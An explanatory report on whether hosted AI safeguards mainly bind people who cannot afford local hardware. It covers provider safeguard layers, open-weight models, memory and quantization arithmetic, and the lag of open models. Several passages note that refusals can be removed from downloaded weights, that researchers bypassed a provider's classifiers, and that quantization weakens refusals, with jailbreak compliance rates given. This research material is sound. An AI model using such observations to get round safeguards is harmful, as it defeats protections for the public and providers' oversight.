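# Who is bound by the safeguards on hosted AI models when running a model yourself needs costly hardware

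## What it means to be bound by a hosted safeguard

A hosted safeguard is a measure that an AI company runs on its own servers to enforce its rules about how people may use its models. Most people use AI through such servers, by typing into a website or app that sends their text to a data centre and returns an answer. A model reached this way is a hosted model, and its provider is the company that built it and serves it under its own rules. The provider can inspect each request as it arrives, and can block it, pass it to a weaker model or close the account that sent it. These measures do not affect a person who runs a different model on a computer at home. Because a computer that can run a capable model costs money, people often argue that hosted safeguards bind mainly the poor.

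### Hosted and open-weight models

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an answer. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and it requires the weights, some software and a machine with enough memory. Providers of hosted models usually keep the weights to themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts Claude and GPT in this group because customers can use them only through an API, an interface through which programs send requests. The developers of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM have published weights that anyone can download and run. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and running one on hardware that the user owns or controls is called local inference.

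Open-weight is a weaker label than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that included the training-data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. The omission matters to someone who wants to rebuild a model but hardly affects someone who only wants to run one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their data and code. The important distinction for safeguards is between sending requests through an API and downloading the weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

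Providers write their rules in usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, applies to anyone who submits inputs, including through cloud companies, authorised resellers or other firms' products. A chatbot built on Claude must disclose that it is an AI but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic, so people can be bound by Anthropic's rules without ever seeing its name. The policies forbid some things that are crimes nearly everywhere, such as making malware for an attack, and others that are legal in many places. For example, Anthropic prohibits erotic chats, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning and real-money gambling.

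Open-weight models can also come with written rules. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with a permissive licence and a usage policy. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes such policies as often missing or non-binding, and frequently in conflict with the model's licence. A download can include the text of a rule, but enforcement depends on where each layer of protection runs.

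### The layers of protection

The first safeguards are account rules, which set who may have an account, from which countries, and how much each account may use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found access controls, regional limits and rate limits at all four. Rate limits are looser for customers in higher tiers. Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth 4,000, while OpenAI's paid tiers unlocked as a customer's total payments rose from $5 to $1,000. The provider enforces these rules on its servers, so running a downloaded model yourself involves no account checks.

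Refusals learned in training are different because they are part of the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and asks it for something dangerous will therefore often still be refused. People with the necessary skill can remove these refusals from a downloaded copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive. A sturdier protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The same report says this can withstand tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. Results are uneven. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering sharply cut a model's knowledge of biological hazards, and another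 in which one form of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run beside the model on the provider's machines and flag requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic uses them on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. When researchers at Amazon found a way past them, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often. When a classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback.

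A developer can publish a classifier alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute considers such add-ons trivial to disable but still useful, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match those built into the hosted service.

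Companies that host models can monitor how people use them over time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, matching against known illegal files, reports from users and review by staff. Anthropic also searches past activity for patterns of misuse. This monitoring requires records of many people's requests, which only the company receiving them has, so it takes place on the company's servers.

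Bans, the last layer, also stay there. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the page's January 2026 edition gave for the previous half-year. In the same period, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures are poor measures of harmful use because the bans also enforce the terms of service and the list of supported regions, and one person can open many accounts.

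A provider can also reverse its decisions about a model it hosts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states that a host can monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model, but loses all these powers over a downloaded copy.

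### Five positions

A person is bound by a hosted safeguard, for a given use, when their requests for that use go to a provider's servers and the provider applies the safeguard to those requests at its ordinary setting. The definition specifies a use because the same person may send legal questions to a hosted model and translate letters with a local one. A person can be bound by a safeguard that never blocks their requests. Someone who asks only for recipes, for example, is bound by the cybersecurity classifiers but will probably never notice them. A person who tricks a classifier once is still bound, because monitoring and bans still apply.

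Whether a bound person could leave depends on their exit cost, which is the money, effort and quality they would have to give up to stop depending on the provider. The exit cost and the provider's decisions about whom to serve together determine which of five positions a person is in.

| Position | Where the request goes | What puts the person there |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with no affordable alternative | The provider's servers, ordinary safeguard | The exit cost is more than they can pay |
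| Bound by choice | The provider's servers, ordinary safeguard | They could pay the exit cost but prefer the hosted model because it is better |
| Exempted | The provider's servers, loosened safeguard | The provider has approved them |
| Excluded | Nowhere, because the provider refuses service | Their country, their record or a government order |
| Outside | Hardware they own or control | They run an open-weight model themselves |

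Exemptions are easy to overlook because exempt users run the model on the same servers as everyone else. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strict classifiers, to the general public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work. Schemes that loosen a safeguard for users who have proved who they are and what they do are called trusted access. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

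Users can go from being bound by a hosted model's safeguards to being excluded from the model without doing anything themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on both new Claude models, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so that day it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

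People outside a hosted safeguard are still subject to the law, like everyone else, and still depend on others. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the popular program llama.cpp, finds that people who run models locally rely on the Hugging Face website to find models, and on its conventions and default settings to load them. A site like this can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it.

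### Four cases

A student whose only computer is a phone is bound by hosted safeguards when seeking help with essays, tutoring or programming at the level of a leading hosted model, and has no affordable alternative. For a narrow task, a model small enough to run on the phone can be an alternative. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use such a model to diagnose a diseased cassava plant from a photo of a leaf, without any connection. A student with that app would not be bound by hosted safeguards when diagnosing plant disease, but still would be for nearly everything else.

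A developer with a gaming PC has more options than the student. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run open-weight models on consumer machines after quantization, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose the developer uses a local model for routine scripts and Claude for difficult bugs. If the local model could handle the bugs tolerably, the developer is bound by choice. If it couldn't, and the developer can't afford a machine that runs a better one, then for that work the developer is as captive as the student. Whether the developer is bound by choice therefore depends largely on how good a substitute has to be, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The largest open-weight models may not help, because serving them takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse,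 Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

The hospital with its own servers is not bound by a hosted provider's safeguards when it uses a model it runs on them. Its motive for running the model locally probably has little to do with safeguards, since Tse and colleagues give sensitive data that must stay on the premises as a main reason for local deployment. Anthropic, for instance, requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about a patient's treatment before the patient receives it as advice. That requirement does not apply to a different model on the hospital's servers, although medical law does. A nurse who uses the hospital's system is subject to the hospital's safeguards instead of the provider's. If the same nurse opens a public chatbot on a phone during a break, that provider's safeguards apply as they would to anyone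 else. Such use is probably common. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, which Gomes cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

People in an unsupported country are excluded from the hosted model, which is easily confused with being free of its safeguards. The provider's classifiers never screen their requests, and its model never answers them. Someone with a good computer can run an open-weight model outside the provider's safeguards, but someone with only a phone may have little beyond small models like the cassava one. Anyone who gets an account despite the rules is bound by the safeguards while the account lasts and risks a ban.

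A third-party host is a company that runs open-weight models built by others and sells access to them. Its customers use the model on the host's servers instead of the original provider's, under whatever rules the host chooses to apply. This common arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of the five positions.

### The argument that safeguards bind the poor

The argument runs in five steps.

1. Hosted safeguards apply only to requests that pass through the provider's servers.
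2. The only way around them is to run a comparable model on one's own hardware.
3. Most people cannot afford that hardware.
4. So the safeguards bind poorer people and regions, while richer ones can leave.
5. As local inference gets cheaper, fewer people are bound.

The first step is sound for account rules, classifiers, monitoring and bans. Learned refusals complicate it a little, since a local user meets them too. The second step is much more open to objection, because people can also get around the safeguards through trusted access or a third-party host, neither of which requires them to own hardware. The second and third steps also both depend heavily on what counts as a "comparable" model. Hardly any household can afford a machine that runs a model matching the best hosted ones, but far more can afford one that runs a model good enough for everyday writing.

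The closest published argument to the regional half of the fourth step comes from Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. Gomes writes that data centres in most countries lack the graphics processors that advanced inference needs, so institutions must either run limited models on ordinary servers or send their data to foreign providers. But Gomes also treats small open-weight models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to get their own AI capacity, which makes local inference partly a tool for poor regions. For frontier open-weight models, Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced actors, because few others can run them.

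The fourth step would not follow from the first three even if they were true. Richer people who can leave the provider may choose not to, and a wealthy firm that stays for the better model is also bound by the safeguards. Some of the poorest people are not bound by them, because they live in countries the provider does not serve or have no internet connection. The fifth step assumes that cheaper inference will reach people as cheaper local inference. Gomes expects that it may instead come as cheap access to commercial APIs, in which case people would pay less but remain on the provider's servers.

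## What hardware a model needs: memory, speed and quantization

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mainly on the computer's memory, which must be large enough to hold the model and fast enough to produce an answer in a tolerable time. Simple formulas give both requirements. Quantization lowers them by storing the model's weights at lower precision, and researchers have measured how much this reduces quality, including in languages other than English.

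### Memory for the weights

The memory that a model's weights need is the number of weights, which developers call parameters, times the bits that each one takes up, divided by eight because a byte is eight bits:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights then takes 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB, and halving the number of bits per weight halves that size.

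| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports an open-weight model of the largest size in the table, released by the French company Mistral in October 2026. At the other end of the table, a laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold even the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, because the operating system also needs some of that memory.

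Real files are somewhat larger than the table's figures because they also store numbers for converting the shortened weights back. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists one popular "4-bit" format at 4.5 bits per weight and another at 5.0. At 4.5 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB instead of 16.

### Memory for the conversation

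A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next token it uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token in the conversation. Software keeps these in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with every token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

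The formula includes a 2 because the cache holds both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model's computation, heads are parallel units within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head stores. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, for each token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 English words, fills 8 GiB (about 8.6 GB).

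If that model has 32 billion parameters and takes 18 GB, a 24 GB graphics card can hold the weights but not the whole conversation as well. The owner can keep conversations shorter, or store the cache at 8 bits to halve its size. Users of some languages reach the limit sooner. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) point out in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* that Bangla text takes more tokens than English text with the same content.

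### Why memory speed limits the answer

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every weight takes part in producing every token. The processor therefore has to read the entire model from memory for each token it writes. *ThinkBit* (2026) notes that this reading, and not the arithmetic, caps the speed of generation. The amount of data that memory can deliver per second is its bandwidth, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

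A dense 32-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. The processor must read all of it to write each token, so a desktop whose memory delivers 273 GB per second can write at most 273 ÷ 18, or about 15, tokens a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the limit is about 4. The processor must also read the conversation's cache, and a full 8 GiB cache lowers the 4.5-bit limit from 15 to about 10.

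Fifteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, but it is slow for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-30B wrote an average of 18,587 tokens of reasoning per problem on a mathematics competition. At 15 tokens a second, each problem would take about 21 minutes.

Actual speeds are lower than the cap set by memory bandwidth. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with llama.cpp on a server without using a graphics card. The model generated 2.8 tokens a second at 16 bits and 5.1 in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. The 4-bit file was less than a third the size of the 16-bit one, so the speed would have more than tripled if bandwidth were the only limit.

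When a model reads a prompt, the processor can handle many tokens in one pass over the weights, so arithmetic becomes more of a limit. Quantization helps less here. Kurt measured 80 prompt tokens a second at 16 bits and 88 with Q4_K_M, while the smallest 3-bit format was slower than either, at 57. At 88 tokens a second, a user who pastes in a 32,768-token document waits at least six minutes for the first word of the answer.

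A provider's server generates more text with the same memory bandwidth than someone running a model alone at home, because each pass over the weights serves many users at once.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model requires less reading from memory per token. Much of each layer is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, meaning they are used to produce a given token. At 4.5 bits the processor reads about 1.7 GB per token, so the desktop with 273 GB per second of memory bandwidth can produce at most about 160 tokens a second, compared with 15 for the dense model. The competition problem then takes about two minutes instead of 21.

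The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to be available. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 16 GB per token, the same as a dense 32-billion-parameter model, but occupies 500 GB. The experts can be left on a disk, but a drive that delivers 7 GB per second would take more than two seconds to supply the 16 GB for a single token.

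Its successor has more parameters, both in total and active at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts the active parameters at 104 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 GB of memory, and the computer must read 52 GB of it for each token. So mixture-of-experts has helped people whose machines have plenty of fairly slow memory, but it has also let developers build open-weight models too large to fit on any ordinary home computer.

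### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps a scale for turning them back into weights. Marie and Fujita (2025) set out the standard procedure in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.62, −0.33, 0.08 and −0.70, and the format has 4 bits, enough for whole numbers from −7 to 7.

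1. Divide the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by the largest whole number. The scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 6.2, −3.3, 0.8 and −7.0.
3. Round to 6, −3, 1 and −7, and store these with the scale.
4. During inference, multiply by the scale again. The weights return as 0.6, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.7.

No weight can change by more than 0.05, half the scale. The errors grow quickly with fewer bits. At 3 bits, the whole numbers run only from −3 to 3, the scale rises to 0.23, and the weight 0.08 becomes zero. At 2 bits, the whole numbers are only −1, 0 and 1, and the four weights become 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.7. As a rule of thumb, according to Kurt, each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of the error.

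A single large weight can also reduce the precision of the other weights that share its scale. If the example had a fifth weight of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0, and both −0.33 and 0.08 would round to zero. Formats therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. A basic 4-bit format in llama.cpp uses groups of 32. Storing a 16-bit scale for each group adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits.

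Plain rounding treats all weights alike, although errors in some weights degrade the model's output more than errors in others. GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023) run sample text through the model to find where errors matter most, and neither requires retraining. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors already made. AWQ finds which inputs to a layer tend to be large and rescales the weights that multiply them, so that rounding those weights causes less error. Both methods are still widely used, though newer ones compete with them.

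### What each bit width costs

The broadest recent comparison comes from Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, who ran more than 800 evaluations on five families of models. They measured how much of its score a model keeps after subtracting what it would get by guessing. These are their results for five sizes of Qwen3 with GPTQ:

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
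|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Quantizing a model to 8 bits causes no measurable loss of quality. At 4 bits, models with at least 4 billion parameters lose little, but the smallest ones lose a good deal. Owners of cheap devices therefore have to use a small model and also lose more of its quality to the same compression. They could avoid this loss by storing the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but it would then take as much memory as a model twice its size at 4 bits.

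The choice of quantization method matters most at 3 bits. The median loss in going from 4 bits to 3 was 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ and 10.8 with AWQ. Large models withstand 3-bit quantization best. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which 3-bit GPTQ lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.7 to 59.2, but lowered the 70-billion-parameter version's score only from 79.0 to 77.0.

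Kurt tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that are closer to what people download. The Q4_K_M format shrank the file from 15 GiB to 4.6 GiB and lowered the average over five benchmarks from 69.5 to 69.2. That is a smaller loss than Zhou and colleagues found for most models of this size, perhaps partly because Q4_K_M uses nearly 5 bits per weight here. The smallest 3-bit file, at 3.4 GiB, lowered the average to 65.5 and the score on school arithmetic problems from 77.6 to 68.3. One 5-bit format scored above the original, probably because of noise.

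Long reasoning is more sensitive to quantization, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In tests by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 76.7% on the competition problems at 16 bits. At 4 bits it scored 50.0% with plain rounding and between 70.0% and 80.0% with better methods. The differences among the better methods mean little, because there were only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. At 3 bits the scores ranged from 20.0% to 63.3%. Qwen3-30B was much less affected, even though only 3 billion of its parameters are active. With every 4-bit method, its average over six reasoning benchmarks stayed within a point of the original or rose above it.

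Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models often write longer reasoning. With the better methods, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote 5% to 12% more at 4 bits. With AWQ at 3 bits, its reasoning became nearly four times as long. One benchmark took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at 16 bits, although the 4-bit version produced each token faster. A user who quantizes a small reasoning model to fit it into memory may therefore gain no speed.

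### Training for fewer than 4 bits

The 2-bit results above come from compressing a model after training. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such models fail by falling into loops and using up their token allowance before finishing. The effect was mild in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and much stronger in an 8-billion-parameter one.

Developers can avoid much of the damage through quantization-aware training, in which the model computes its answers with rounded weights while the training process adjusts a full-precision copy of them until the rounded version performs well. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) applied this to Qwen3-4B at 2 bits. The model solved 78.3% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 4.8% after GPTQ. *Right On Q* (2026) trained the compressed model on text it generated itself,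 and brought 3-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and 8B within four points of full precision on the average of nine benchmarks.

This training needs far more computing power than plain rounding, but someone only has to do it once, and then everyone can download the result. What owners of small devices can run at 2 or 3 bits will therefore depend a lot on whether developers produce such versions.

The labels on these formats can understate a model's size. A ternary model, whose weights take only three values, needs about 1.58 bits per weight in theory. *ThinkBit* found that the company PrismML's ternary version of Qwen3-1.7B takes 2.15, because the file uses 2 bits for each weight and also stores scales. Such differences can account for up to 50% of a model's size, so file size is a better guide than the advertised number of bits.

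### Losses in other languages

Most tests of quantization are in English. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, gave exam questions in eight languages to small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models before and after 4-bit quantization. The larger Gemma model lost 4.3 points in English, 7.1 in Swahili and 11.4 in Arabic. But the smaller one lost 4.9 in English and only 0.7 in Arabic, so the damage is hard to predict from the language alone. Soualhi turned off the models' reasoning mode, and leaving it on might have recovered part of the loss.

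For speakers of these languages, a model's weakness in their language before quantization is often a bigger problem than quantization itself. At 16 bits, the larger Gemma model scored 65.5% in English, 49.2% in Swahili and 23.0% in Yoruba, on questions where guessing gets 10%. Quantization lowered the Yoruba score by 4.8 points, much less than the 42 points by which it already trailed English.

At 3 bits the damage differs more between languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed Qwen2.5-3B with GPTQ, using English sample text, as is common. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose 1.35-fold in English, 2.7-fold in Hindi and 4.4-fold in Arabic. Accuracy on exam questions fell by similar amounts in English, from 64.7% to 41.8%, and in Korean, from 50.0% to 28.1%. But guessing gets 25% on these four-option questions, so the Korean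 score could not have fallen much further. Thomas then trained a correction of about 7 MB for each language. Across two models, the corrections recovered most of the lost ability to predict text in languages such as Arabic and Korean, but on average only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy.

The pattern is similar for translation. Marie and Fujita tested five models on 55 languages with COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. At 4 bits, the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models rarely lost more than a point. At 2 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points when translating from English into French or Japanese, and 16 to 17 points into Bengali or Malayalam.

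Some studies found no such penalty. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) found no significant extra harm in Norwegian, but the model it tested had 70 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all their accuracy in Bangla. An 8-bit build of gpt-oss-20b fell to the level of guessing on one test, but Hossain and colleagues caution that the way its maker prepared it may be to blame. These results fit with the others if the harm is concentrated in small models with few bits per weight, which are unfortunately the models that cheap devices can run.

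It helps a little to compress a model using sample text in the language it will be used in. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports a consistent but modest gain from mixing languages. When Marie and Fujita compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits, its score for translation into Bengali fell by about 31 points. Using Bengali sample text instead of English raised the score by 3 points.

### What quantization does to refusals

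A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but quantization can weaken them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held up. Seven of the ten were quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. The llama.cpp formats with 4 or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points.

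Kaya found that quantization can make a model either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. A 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model past its refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, and a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original.

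Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled and random ones to test whether any disturbance of the same size would do this. On average, these changed almost nothing, whereas doubling the real errors strengthened the effects and halving them weakened them. Refusals therefore depend on exactly how a build rounds the weights. That may be why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B, though their prompts also differed. In Kadadekar's tests, the model's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused over 20 points less often. Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M.

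This matters little to someone who could remove the refusals anyway, but it matters more to a school or parent who installs a small model and assumes it refuses what the original refused.

### Distillation

Distillation is another way to get a smaller model. Developers train a new model with fewer weights (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher).

One way is to train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each possible next token. If the teacher gives "Nairobi" a probability of 90% and "Mombasa" 6%, the student learns both figures, which contain more information than the correct word alone. The other way is to have the teacher write many answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This also works when the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities.

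In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to train several smaller models. The smallest, R1-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes 3 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. A small model trained this way can learn much of the larger model's way of working through problems, but it has far less room to store facts.

Distillation combines well with quantization. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* quantized R1-Qwen-1.5B to 3 bits, and the model's average score was 5.5 points lower than at 16 bits.

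### What fits on which device

In *How Much RAM Do You Need To Run A Local AI Model?*, Alvi (2026) recommends 16 GB of memory for a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters, and models with 3 to 7 billion parameters for a computer with 8 GB. Alvi suggests that anything above 16 GB is enough for models with 32 billion parameters, but that looks optimistic because the weights alone take 18 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. A more realistic minimum is 24 GB.

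A gaming card has its own memory, which is usually much faster than a laptop's but no larger. Software can split a model between the card and the computer's main memory, but the slower memory then limits the overall speed. A desktop with 128 GB of memory can hold a dense model with 70 billion parameters, but with a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second it would generate at most 7 tokens a second. Such machines are better suited to mixture-of-experts models. They still can't hold a model with a trillion parameters, which would have to be compressed to less than one bit per weight to fit.

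The table below assumes 4.5 bits per weight. The room for weights is a rough estimate of the memory left after accounting for the operating system and a conversation of moderate length.

| Device | Memory | Room for weights | Largest model | Example that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget phone | 4 GB | 1.5 GB | About 2.5 billion parameters | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Basic laptop | 8 GB | 4 GB | About 7 billion | Qwen3-4B |
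| Better laptop | 16 GB | 10 GB | About 18 billion | Qwen3-8B |
| Gaming card | 16 GB | 13 GB | About 23 billion | Qwen3-14B |
| High-end gaming card | 24 GB | 20 GB | About 35 billion | Qwen3-32B |
| Large-memory desktop | 128 GB | 110 GB | About 195 billion | gpt-oss-120b |
| Server with eight data-centre processors | 1,128 GB | 900 GB | About 1.6 trillion | Kimi K2.6, but not Kimi K3 |

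## How far a local model can replace a hosted one

The argument that safeguards bind the poor depends on the price of running a "comparable" model at home, and whether a model is comparable depends on the task. Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking the landlord to fix the boiler. If the hosted model's letter is flawless and the local model's has one clumsy sentence, the tenant loses almost nothing by using the local model. A mathematician looking for an error in a proof loses the whole benefit if only the hosted model can find it. The tenant can therefore replace the hosted model for little more than the price of a modest computer, but no ordinary computer could run a model that would replace it for the mathematician.

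Tasks also differ in whether they get harder over time. A lease is no harder to summarise this year than last, so once a laptop model can do it well, a tenant no longer needs a hosted model for it. A security team whose attackers use the newest models needs a model about as good as theirs, and that standard rises with every release. A local model that is always six months behind may never be good enough for the team, however much it improves.

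### Two lags behind the best models

A model on a home computer trails the best hosted models for two reasons. The first, the open lag, is that open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The second, the size lag, is that the best open-weight models are too big for a home computer, so the owner has to run a smaller, weaker one. People often quote only the open lag, which understates how far a home model trails.

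In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI compared the trend in scores for the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the trend for the best models of any kind. It assumed 4-bit weights and a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, which limited the local models to 28 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the later RTX 5090.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
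|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The Arena result fits that warning, since Arena has no answer key to train on.

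In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models of any size lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

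*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, argues that such figures are too low. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open one doing so. The lag was 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. This suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, probably because developers train on the published questions or similar ones. Some of the difference may come from how the models were tested. Testers often run open models through third-party hosts, which sometimes serve them badly, and OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Both would make open models look further behind than they are.

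Other groups' results mostly fall between the low and high estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026, and about seven months in a September test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

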